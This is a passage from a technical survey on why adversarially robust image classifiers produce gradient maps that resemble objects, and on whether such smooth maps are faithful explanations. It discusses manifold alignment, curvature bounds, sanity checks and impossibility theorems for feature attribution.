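where $\beta^\dagger$ is the biases' contribution to the gap between the two logits. If the last two terms are small, a robust network must have a large overlap. If they are large, the bound says little. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) proves a related bound, in which the distance to the boundary cannot exceed $\lVert x\rVert_2$ by more than a similar bias term. Both results limit robustness from above, so neither guarantees that a network with aligned gradients is robust.

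To test the relation, Etmann and colleagues trained networks with different strengths of a penalty on the squared loss gradient. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness, but there was no visible correlation across individual images. The signed overlap $x\cdot g$ had a median near zero, so on about half the images the map overlapped with the photographic negative. On MNIST, robustness and alignment were closely correlated from image to image, but the median alignment stopped rising in the most robust models. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty made the ImageNet networks more nearly linear, and so closer to the linear case, where the overlap argument is exact. The argument can therefore explain a trend across models, but not why a particular photograph gets a recognisable map.

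### Closeness to natural images

Another approach compares the gradient with the ways natural images vary, rather than with the single image under study. Kim and colleagues trained a generative model on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used it to project adversarial images onto an approximate data manifold. Adversarial images for adversarially trained networks lay closer to the manifold than those for standard networks, and training against stronger attacks brought them closer still.

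Kim and colleagues conjecture that a standard network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. They observed both effects in a small network trained on two clouds of points in a plane. A tilted boundary still separates the training images, but a small step in one of these directions can cross it and lead away from natural images. In photographs, the directions with little variance are mostly high frequencies, so removing the tilt would also make the gradient map smoother.

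Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the gradient more directly by computing the fraction of its length that lies in the data manifold's tangent space at each image. This space contains the directions in which we can change the image slightly and still have a natural image. They estimated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. A random vector scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the tangent space and $d$ is the number of input values. For their version of CIFAR-10, $k=144$ and $d=3072$, so the random score is about 0.22.

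Standard networks' gradients scored better than random on all six datasets, and adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget improved the scores further. The fraction fell during standard training as the network fitted the labels more closely, but adversarial training avoided this decline. This resembles the learning order described in the section on spectral bias, where a network fits the simplest structure first, but Bordt and colleagues did not measure frequency.

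Bordt and colleagues split explanation maps for MNIST into a part in the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it, and ran a user study without telling participants that the pictures were explanations. Participants found the tangent-space part more structured, which is evidence of plausibility. However, the researchers point out that even random directions in the tangent space look structured, so a map in that space always has structure but may not show what matters for the decision.

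### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues used this geometry to explain why robust training should have this effect. They first distinguish the data manifold from a smaller "signal manifold". In a dataset of cats and dogs photographed against the same range of backgrounds, for example, the background varies but carries no information about the label. They call the informative part of the image the signal and the rest the distractor.

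The best possible classifier ignores the distractor. By Bayes' rule, when the classes are equally common, the gradient of its log-probability for class $i$ is

$$\nabla\log p(i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid i)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j).$$

Each $\nabla\log p(x\mid j)$ points towards images that are more typical of class $j$. The background contributes equally to every term, and the probabilities add up to one, so its contribution cancels and the remaining gradient lies in the signal. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that a classifier's gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on the signal manifold.

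The next step connects the direction of the gradient to robustness. Let $u$ be random noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ the part of it perpendicular to the tangent space. A model is off-manifold robust, relative to its overall robustness, if the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

is small. For weak noise, $f(x+u)-f(x)\approx u\cdot\nabla f$. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the denominator is then $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert_2^2$, and the numerator is $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. The ratio therefore equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. Suppose the gradient has a component of length 3 in the tangent space and one of length 4 perpendicular to it. The off-manifold share is 16/25, or 64%. If training shrinks the perpendicular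 component to 1, the share falls to 10%, and the whole gradient shrinks from 5 to about 3.2. The model has become more robust, and its map now looks more like a change that could occur in a natural image.

This equivalence does not explain why training would shrink one component more than the other. A gradient penalty treats every direction alike, and so does an $\ell_2$ attack. The asymmetry comes from the clean loss. We can split a squared gradient penalty into two parts:

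$$\underbrace{L+\lambda\lVert\nabla_{\text{on}}f\rVert_2^2}_{\text{on the manifold}}\;+\;\underbrace{\lambda\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}}f\rVert_2^2}_{\text{off the manifold}} .$$

A classifier can tell cats from dogs only if its output changes somewhere between pictures of the two, so a large cut in on-manifold sensitivity would raise the clean loss. The penalty can remove off-manifold sensitivity without raising that loss, because off-manifold sensitivity contributes nothing to accuracy on natural images.

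In a linear model, each gradient-descent step changes the weights by a combination of training images, so ordinary training never alters the component of the initial weights that is perpendicular to all those images. The model's input gradient is its weight vector, so that component stays in the gradient map as random noise. Weight decay, which here is the same as a gradient penalty, shrinks it to zero, while the loss maintains the part of the weights made from training images.

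Srinivas and colleagues do not prove that deep networks behave this way. Their argument also implies that sensitivity is preserved along the data manifold, while their hypothesis concerns the signal manifold. The two manifolds coincide only when the data contain no distractor. To test a case where they differ, the researchers trained networks on MNIST digits with a distractor, the letter "A", placed above or below each one. Even the standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training increased that difference considerably.

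### Resemblance rises, peaks and falls

For the main experiments, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using several robust training methods, each at a range of strengths. The methods included gradient penalties, training on noisy images and $\ell_2$ adversarial training. They perturbed test images by a fixed distance, either along an estimated 128-dimensional tangent space or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the network's output changed.

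To measure resemblance, they needed a reference picture for each image. They used the score $\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)$, the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class. (This "score" is unrelated to the class scores of a classifier.) A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, provides an estimate:

$$\nabla_x\log p_\sigma(x)\approx\frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2},$$

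where $D(x,\sigma)$ is the model's denoised version of $x$ at noise level $\sigma$. They then compared the score with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on the internal activations of another network. As training put more weight on robustness, the models passed through three regimes:

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
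|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | High | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Still high | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Falling |

The pattern was the same across training methods. On ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, similarity also rose, peaked and fell. On full-size ImageNet, the researchers tested only existing robust models, and similarity rose throughout. The loss of accuracy in the excessive regime matches the clean-loss argument, which predicts that a model can lose on-manifold sensitivity only by classifying worse.

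The sensitivity measurements support a weaker conclusion than they may seem to, because a model can be more robust off the manifold than on it while most of its gradient still points off the manifold. On CIFAR-10 there are 128 tangent directions and 2,944 perpendicular ones, 23 times as many. For small perturbations of equal length, the output therefore has to be about 4.8 times less sensitive off the manifold than on it before half of the gradient's squared length lies in the tangent space.

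Another gap is that the result about the best possible classifier concerns the gradient of the log-probability, but the experiments used logit gradients. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit changes all the logit gradients by $\nabla h$ but leaves the probabilities, the loss and the robustness the same. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites an earlier demonstration that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss. It argues that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because the attack used in training depends on the gradient. But that attack follows the loss gradient, in which $h$ cancels out, so adversarial training doesn't rule out the manipulation for logits. The theory therefore doesn't require a robust model's logit gradients to resemble the score, which makes the measured resemblance more surprising and partly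 unexplained.

Srinivas and colleagues list the diffusion model as a limitation because its score is only a proxy for the gradient of the best classifier. The score covers the whole image, including the background, while that gradient should show only the signal. They also note that some datasets have no distractor. In a dataset with many varied classes, even the background may be informative, in which case no part of the gradient should be blank.

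### Low frequency as a by-product

The manifold account could explain the spectral findings without giving frequency any causal role. Photographs have most of their energy at low image frequencies, so a gradient that resembles the difference between two photographs will also have most of its energy there. If amplitude falls as $1/q$, roughly three quarters of the energy between 1 and 16 cycles lies below 8 cycles, compared with a quarter for static. On this view, robust training removes off-manifold components, most of which happen to be high-frequency, and the gradient map becomes smoother as a side effect.

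However, some tangent directions contain plenty of fine detail. If an object moves very slightly sideways, the difference between the two pictures is approximately the spatial derivative of the first. Differentiation cancels the $1/q$ fall in amplitude, so the difference picture has a roughly flat spectrum, like static. It still shows the object's outline, because its waves line up at the edges. A gradient on the manifold can therefore be rough and still recognisable. The edges and outlines in robust models' maps look more like such a direction than like a blurred picture.

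The two accounts are hard to separate in the existing measurements. An autoencoder that compresses a CIFAR-10 image into 128 numbers cannot reproduce all its fine detail, so the estimated tangent space probably contains too little of that detail. Some of the sensitivity that Srinivas and colleagues classify as off-manifold may therefore be sensitivity to high image frequencies. Experiments with points in a plane avoid this problem because two coordinates have no image frequency. The tilted boundary in Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that the manifold mechanism can operate by itself, but it doesn't show how much the mechanism contributes in photographs.

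Heavily regularised models offer a better test. If maps look like objects because they are smooth, stronger regularisation should keep improving the resemblance, or at least not reduce it. The manifold account predicts that the resemblance declines once the model loses on-manifold sensitivity, which is what Srinivas and colleagues found. The account makes no definite prediction about the spectrum of the maps as this happens.

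In the linear model from the section on adversarial training, the weight on a component with $q$ cycles was proportional to $q/(1+\lambda q^2)$. As $\lambda$ grows, the pattern approaches $1/q$, which is the difference between the two class averages. The map becomes very smooth, but it shows the same blurred average for every image. If deep networks behave similarly, smoothness would keep increasing after resemblance had begun to fall, which would show that they are separate effects. Srinivas and colleagues did not measure the image frequencies of their over-regularised models' gradients, and nobody else seems to have published such a measurement.

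### Training for aligned gradients

If robust training produces aligned gradients, it is natural to ask whether training for aligned gradients produces robustness. Ganz and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the ordinary loss:

$$L+\lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x z_c(x),\,t_c(x)\big)\Big).$$

Here $t_c(x)$ is a target image showing how $x$ should change to look more like class $c$. The term depends on the direction of each logit gradient, not its length, and training uses no perturbed images. The simplest targets subtract $x$ from a representative of the class, such as the average of its training images. The more elaborate ones subtract a diffusion model's score for images in general from its score for class $c$.

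The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with accuracy measured under AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18: clean | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | ViT: clean | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Aligned with class averages | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 0.2 |
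| Aligned with diffusion scores | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 | 85.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 | 72.8 | 43.0 | 8.1 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 | 62.2 | 42.8 | 24.6 |

Aligning the ResNet-18's gradients with diffusion scores gave it most of the $\ell_2$ robustness of adversarial training. The same method made the vision transformer considerably more robust than adversarial training did. It also did better on STL, which has only 5,000 training images, reaching 66.0% accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack, compared with 46.0% for $\ell_2$ adversarial training. Increasing $\lambda$ made the models more robust and made their gradients look more recognisable. When Ganz and colleagues added the alignment term to an existing adversarial training method, accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack rose from 43.5% to 45.8%.

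These effects are large under a strong attack, and they show that resemblance is more than a side effect of robust training. But several features of the objective could have caused them. The comparison with adversarial training is uneven because the diffusion model provides information about images that the classifier would otherwise have to learn. The objective also doesn't constrain the gradient's length, so the gradients may have shrunk during training.

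The simpler targets also affect where the decision boundaries lie. If a logit's gradient pointed from every image exactly towards a fixed representative $r_c$, the logit could depend only on the distance to $r_c$. In the simplest case, $z_c=-\tfrac12\lVert x-r_c\rVert_2^2$, the decision boundaries are flat and lie halfway between the representatives. Such a classifier would be crude but hard to fool, because its boundaries would lie far from most images. The trained networks followed the targets only partly, but this should still make their boundaries more like those of the simple classifier.

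The experiment doesn't distinguish between the spectral and manifold accounts either. A class average is a very smooth image, so training a gradient to match it also removes the gradient's high frequencies. A useful control would be to scramble the phases of the target images, which would keep their spectra but destroy any resemblance to objects. If robustness disappeared with the scrambled targets, the resemblance would matter, but if it remained, smoothness might be enough to produce it.

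### Recent evidence for and against

Privacy research has since found a related pattern in model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct recognisable examples of a classifier's training classes from the trained model. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) compared face-recognition models that used a range of privacy defences and training methods, and found that inversion generally recovered more recognisable structure from models that were more robust to adversarial attacks. They suggest that robust models' gradients may concentrate on meaningful directions, and cite off-manifold robustness as a possible reason.

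This evidence is indirect. The reconstructions come from an image generator that can produce only realistic faces, so some of their realism comes from the generator rather than the classifier. Smith and colleagues also caution that alignment with the generator's images is different from alignment with the signal manifold. The measured relation depended on which classifier evaluated the reconstructions, and was stronger when that classifier was itself adversarially trained.

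Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) build on this resemblance in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*. They use robust models' internal features to measure how different two images look, then search for meaningful changes that would alter a standard model's answer. They stress that staying on the data manifold does not guarantee a meaningful change, because earlier work found adversarial examples there too. So a gradient in the tangent space can still point towards a change that fools the model without changing what a person sees.

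The evidence that casts the most doubt comes from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all the inputs that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually above 90%. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until the network is confident. They did this for 18 CIFAR-10 networks and estimated how many dimensions the samples vary in.

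By one measure, natural images of a single class vary in about 10 dimensions. Samples from a standard network varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, and samples from the most robust networks still varied in about 250. The main directions of variation in the robust networks' samples matched those of natural images barely better than chance. Recognisable animals appeared only in samples from the most robust networks, and only for the classes whose samples varied in the fewest dimensions. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, the samples of every class looked like noise.

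The spectra changed more gradually. Samples from standard networks had a flat spectrum, and those from more robust networks had progressively less energy at high frequencies, although none matched the $1/q^2$ decline in power seen in natural images. A more natural spectrum was therefore not enough to make the samples recognisable. The flatness is partly due to the starting noise, because a standard network becomes confident after such a small change that the sample is still mostly noise.

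Salvatore and colleagues' findings seem to contradict the high similarity scores that Srinivas and colleagues reported because the two groups examined different parts of the input space. Srinivas and colleagues computed gradients at real photographs, where the clean loss and the robustness penalty both constrain the network during training. Salvatore and colleagues started from noise, far from any training image, where neither constrains it directly. Kaur and colleagues also started from photographs when they made pictures with noise-averaged classifiers. A robust model's gradient can resemble an object near natural images without the model having learned, across the whole input space, what the object looks like.

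## When a smooth gradient map is a faithful explanation

A gradient map that resembles an object is plausible, but whether it is also faithful depends on what we want to learn from it. By definition, the input gradient gives the exact rate at which the output changes under an infinitesimal change to the picture, however the model was trained. People usually want to know about larger changes, such as what would happen if the dog's ear were darker. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, also warn that users often assume an explanation for one input applies to similar inputs. For these purposes, a gradient is faithful only as far as it stays accurate away from the input where we computed it.

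### How far a gradient stays accurate

Take a model with a single input,

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x),\qquad f'(x)=1+10\cos(1000x).$$

The derivative swings between −9 and 11. But the ripple changes the output by at most 0.02 from trough to peak, so the average slope over a step of 0.1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The derivative is negative at about 47% of inputs, even though raising $x$ by more than 0.02 always raises the output.

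Suppose $x$ is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 1. At $x=0$, the slope is 11. If we brighten the pixel by one level, or 1/255, the gradient predicts that the output will rise by 0.043, but it falls by 0.003. The gradient is correct for much smaller changes, which are too small for an ordinary image file to store.

Curvature limits this kind of error. If the gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then

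$$\big|f(x+\delta)-f(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla f(x)\big|\le\tfrac12K\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 .$$

For a step along the gradient, the predicted change is $\lVert\nabla f\rVert_2\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, so the error is at most 10% of the prediction if the step is no longer than $0.2\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert_2/K$. In the ripple example, $K=0.01\times1000^2=10{,}000$. Even where the slope is 11, the bound guarantees 10% accuracy only for steps up to 0.00022, about one eighteenth of a brightness level. If we replace 1000 with 10 in the formula for $f$, the slope stays between 0.9 and 1.1 and $K$ falls to 1. The guarantee then covers steps up to 0.18, or about 46 levels, from any starting point.

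A smoother model in this sense has a gradient that is informative over a wider range. This range depends on the ratio of gradient to curvature, so dividing every output by 100 doesn't change it. The small gradients of robust models therefore aren't evidence that their maps are more faithful. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report a more relevant result. After adversarial fine-tuning, an attack with one gradient step did nearly as much damage as one with 20, which suggests that the loss gradient at the clean image remains informative throughout the attack budget.

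The bound does not depend on spatial smoothness. The chessboard classifier has $K=0$, so its rough map predicts the effect of any change exactly, however large. The model $\sin(\omega\bar x)$ has a perfectly smooth map, but if $\omega$ is large, a tiny change in brightness makes the map useless. A smooth map therefore indicates faithfulness only if whatever smoothed it also lowered the curvature.

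Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similar condition by considering what a user can learn from an explanation. The user knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions, then sees one prediction and an explanation of it. The explanation is informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. For linear functions the gradient is informative, because together with one prediction it determines the whole function. But if the class also contains every differentiable function within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a linear one, the gradient rules out nothing. They prove this by taking any function that fits the prediction and altering it in a tiny neighbourhood of the explained input until it has the required gradient, which leaves its values on the rest of the sample unchanged.

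Günther and colleagues prove that limiting the gradient's size does not solve the problem, because the gradient can still change arbitrarily fast, but that limiting both its size and its rate of change does. This suggests that low curvature, rather than a small gradient, is the property that matters. Their standard is weak, however, because ruling out predictions in any neighbourhood with positive probability is enough to meet it. A class with $K=10{,}000$ therefore passes. Their results concern tabular data, and they leave the connection with robust image classifiers to future work.

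### Smoothing the model or smoothing the explanation

There are two ways to get a cleaner map. We can train a smoother network and display its own gradient, or keep the network and display the gradient of a smoother surrogate. SmoothGrad takes the second route, since its map is the gradient of the noise-averaged network. For the ripple model, its result depends on the noise level $\sigma$:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Range of SmoothGrad slopes |
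|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | −9 to 11 |
| 0.001 | −5.1 to 7.1 |
| 0.003 | 0.89 to 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 1 everywhere |

At $\sigma=0.1$, SmoothGrad predicts the effect of a step of 0.1 much better than the raw gradient does, but predicts the effect of an infinitesimal step much worse. A surrogate can therefore be more faithful for one question and less faithful for another. The user has to know which question the map is suited to, and a small change in $\sigma$ can alter that. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* reports that the choice of noise level can lead to inconsistent explanations, and proposes a way to set a standard level.

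Smoothing the explanation also hides the steep slopes that a small attack might exploit. This is a problem unless the predictions come from the averaged network, as in randomized smoothing.

SoftPlus can be used to smooth only the explanation or to train the network itself. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) keeps the trained weights of a ReLU network and substitutes SoftPlus only when computing the explanation. For a network with one layer, this is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples and nearly Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation is about $1.7/\beta$. The substitution is meant to resist attackers who alter an image so that its explanation turns into a map of their choice. Lowering $\beta$ recovered the original map with much less computation than SmoothGrad. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead trained their networks with SoftPlus, so the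 smoother map comes from the same network that makes the predictions.

### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a number for what smoothing the explanation costs. For a network $f$ and a surrogate $\tilde f$, they define the explanation gap as

$$G(f,\tilde f)=\int\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\rVert_2^2\,dx ,$$

where the integral runs over the data. Most explanation methods never specify their surrogate, so nobody can compute this directly. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that surrogates mainly suppress the network's high frequencies, which their theorem links to fine detail in the map. As a proxy they therefore use the absolute difference in expected frequency (the average image frequency of a map) between the raw gradient and the explanation.

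The table gives their results for convolutional networks on Imagenette, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000. GradCAM builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer.

| Explanation | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | SoftPlus ($\beta=0.9$): expected frequency | SoftPlus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
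| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

SmoothGrad makes the ReLU network's map smoother but produces the largest gap in the table, whereas the SoftPlus network's raw gradient is even smoother and has no gap. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that controlling a network's spectrum can give smoother explanations "without compromising faithfulness".

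But the raw gradient's gap is zero for every network, however erratic, because the measure takes the raw gradient as the truth. In the ripple example, replacing $f$ with the straight line $\tilde f(x)=x$ changes the output by at most 0.01, but the squared difference in slope averages 50, so the line would be unfaithful by this measure. Yet over a step of 0.1, the line's slope is within 0.2 of the true average slope, while the raw gradient typically misses it by about 7.

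The proxy loses further information because two quite different maps can have the same expected frequency. Turning a map upside down moves the highlighted pixels to the wrong part of the picture but leaves the proxy at zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues list invariance to shifts and rotations as an advantage. Expected frequency also does not depend on the gradient's size, so the proxy cannot detect an error in that size.

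An explanation with a large gap differs from the raw gradient, but one with a small gap may differ too, because the gap compares only the average frequencies of the two maps. Integrated Gradients, for example, measures a different quantity from the raw gradient, yet its gap in the ReLU network is only 0.007. Guided Backpropagation has no gap in the SoftPlus network, probably because it only changes how gradients pass through ReLU units and that network has none.

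### A term that every logit shares

Even an accurate gradient can be irrelevant to the classification if we differentiate the wrong output. As the previous section mentioned, adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes each logit gradient by $\nabla g$ but leaves the probabilities the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, trace this to the softmax, where the extra factor cancels:

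$$\frac{e^{z_c+g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g}}=\frac{e^g\,e^{z_c}}{e^g\sum_j e^{z_j}}=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

For example, let $g(x)=1000\,t\cdot x$, where $t$ is a picture of a teapot. The logit map for every class and every photograph then shows a teapot. Low curvature does not prevent this, because $g$ is linear. The map correctly predicts changes in the logit, but a logit affects the classification only through its difference from the other logits.

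The gradients of the probabilities, the loss and the difference between two logits all escape the problem. So does the gradient of the log-probability,

$$\nabla\log p_c=\nabla z_c-\sum_j p_j\nabla z_j ,$$

because the probabilities add up to one and $\nabla g$ cancels. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a convolutional network. After such a change, heat maps based on logits were strongly distorted, while those based on probabilities remained the same. The gradient of a logit difference also avoids the faint maps that the loss and the probabilities give when the network is confident, but it explains only why the network prefers one class to a particular alternative.

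Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a high-frequency, low-amplitude sine wave to the loss can greatly change the loss gradient while barely changing the loss. This ripple alters the model's response to very small input changes, and a limit on curvature rules it out. The shared term, by contrast, changes no predictions, so no test of the model's decisions can detect it.

Ordinary training does not control the shared term, so it is puzzling that logit maps show any structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits act as an implicit model of the images in each class, and that the logit gradient points towards more typical images. To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that strengthened or weakened the match between this implicit model and the data.

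| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Stronger match | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Weaker match | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

The last column gives the share of images, made by starting from noise and following a logit gradient, that a separately trained classifier assigned to the intended class. Judged by eye, the logit maps followed a similar pattern, and the network with the weaker match had the noisiest ones. Yet that network classified images more accurately than the one with the stronger match, so the quality of a logit map is a poor guide to how well the network separates the classes. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain classifiers, with a limited exception for networks with a gradient penalty or a stronger match, whose gradients estimate the data distribution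 more reliably.

### Sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed as a minimum requirement that an explanation should change when the model does. In their first test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

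Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in maps from an Inception network with several randomised blocks, but the signed values no longer correlated with the original ones. The method multiplies the gradient by the image (minus a baseline), so the image's structure appears in the map.

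Plain gradients can also show outlines when the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter across the image, passes the responses through ReLU and adds them up. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform region these units are either all active or all inactive, so the map is flat. The pattern changes at an edge, so the map traces the edges in the picture even if the filter is random. The outlines that make robust models' maps look convincing are therefore not in themselves evidence of what those models have learned.

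Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that one of the similarity measures used in these tests favours noise. Two independent noise maps have almost no similarity, so a method that ignored the model and returned new random noise each time would pass. A smoother map can score worse than a noisy one without being less faithful.

Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the full network can't respond to it, whatever the weights in the upper layers. Faithful maps from before and after randomisation should therefore match over the lake. When the researchers blurred patches of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect substantially better than plain gradients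 did. But a map of the object's edges might also pick out the patches that matter, so this result does not show that Guided Backpropagation is faithful.

The outcome also depends on the details of the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks on which guided and plain backpropagation do equally well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that the method of randomisation affects the result, and suggests that random weights may make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a raw gradient map could change because the network's curvature changed, whether or not the original map was a useful explanation. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, especially for a noisy map.

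### Impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an explanation lets a user infer how the model behaves near an input. For example, the user may want to know whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the output. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The values assigned to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline.
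- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get on its own.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, are both linear and complete. Completeness means that the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. "Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" shows that, for sufficiently flexible models such as ordinary neural networks, no rule based on these explanations can guarantee better results than random guessing when inferring how the model behaves near the input. Completeness makes the explanation depend on what the model does near the baseline, so we can alter the model far from the input to produce any explanation we like without changing its behaviour near the input.

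Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a gradient can reliably separate features that matter from those that do not, provided that the changes are small enough. The curvature bound gives a definite size. Suppose we want to distinguish a feature that changes the output by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ within a distance $\delta$ from one that changes it by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. If the curvature is at most $K$, checking whether the size of the derivative exceeds $3\varepsilon/4$ always works for

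$$\delta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2K}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, this allows steps of 0.5 when $K=1$, but only 0.00005 when $K=10{,}000$.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then changed one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used each explanation to predict the direction of the effect and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Every method they tried, including plain gradients and SmoothGrad, was close to random guessing. Changes of between 1% and 50% gave similar results. Gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because the models were simpler. This fits the curvature argument, but Bilodeau and colleagues did not measure curvature or test robust networks.

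Later work has tried to relax the requirements. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness but keeps linearity, building explanations of complex models from those of very simple ones. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a different limit, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order all at once. Their evidence comes mostly from tabular data, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated too, so the maps for two networks could rank the same pixels differently while each is faithful to its own network.

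Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and querying the model directly. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in a feature, and we want to detect an effect larger than $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random queries, they prove that the chance of detecting it is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n ,$$

with no false alarms. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five queries give a 92% chance. With $L=10$, a chance of 90% takes 57. A model with smaller slopes is therefore easier to examine in this way, even if its gradient map is no more faithful. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and for ten pixels Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries even with $L=1$.

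## Tests of faithfulness in robust models

Most tests of gradient maps query the model directly, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The researcher ranks the pixels by the size of their derivatives, alters the highest-ranked ones and records how much the output changes. If the model depends on those pixels, the change should be large. This works fairly well for comparing several maps of one model. It is harder to tell whether a robust model's map is more faithful than a standard model's, because the two models react differently to altered images regardless of what their maps show.

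### Removing pixels

Deletion and Insertion are two common scores. Deletion blanks out pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the probability of the original class as they are removed. A small area under this curve counts as good, because the probability fell quickly. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area counts as good.

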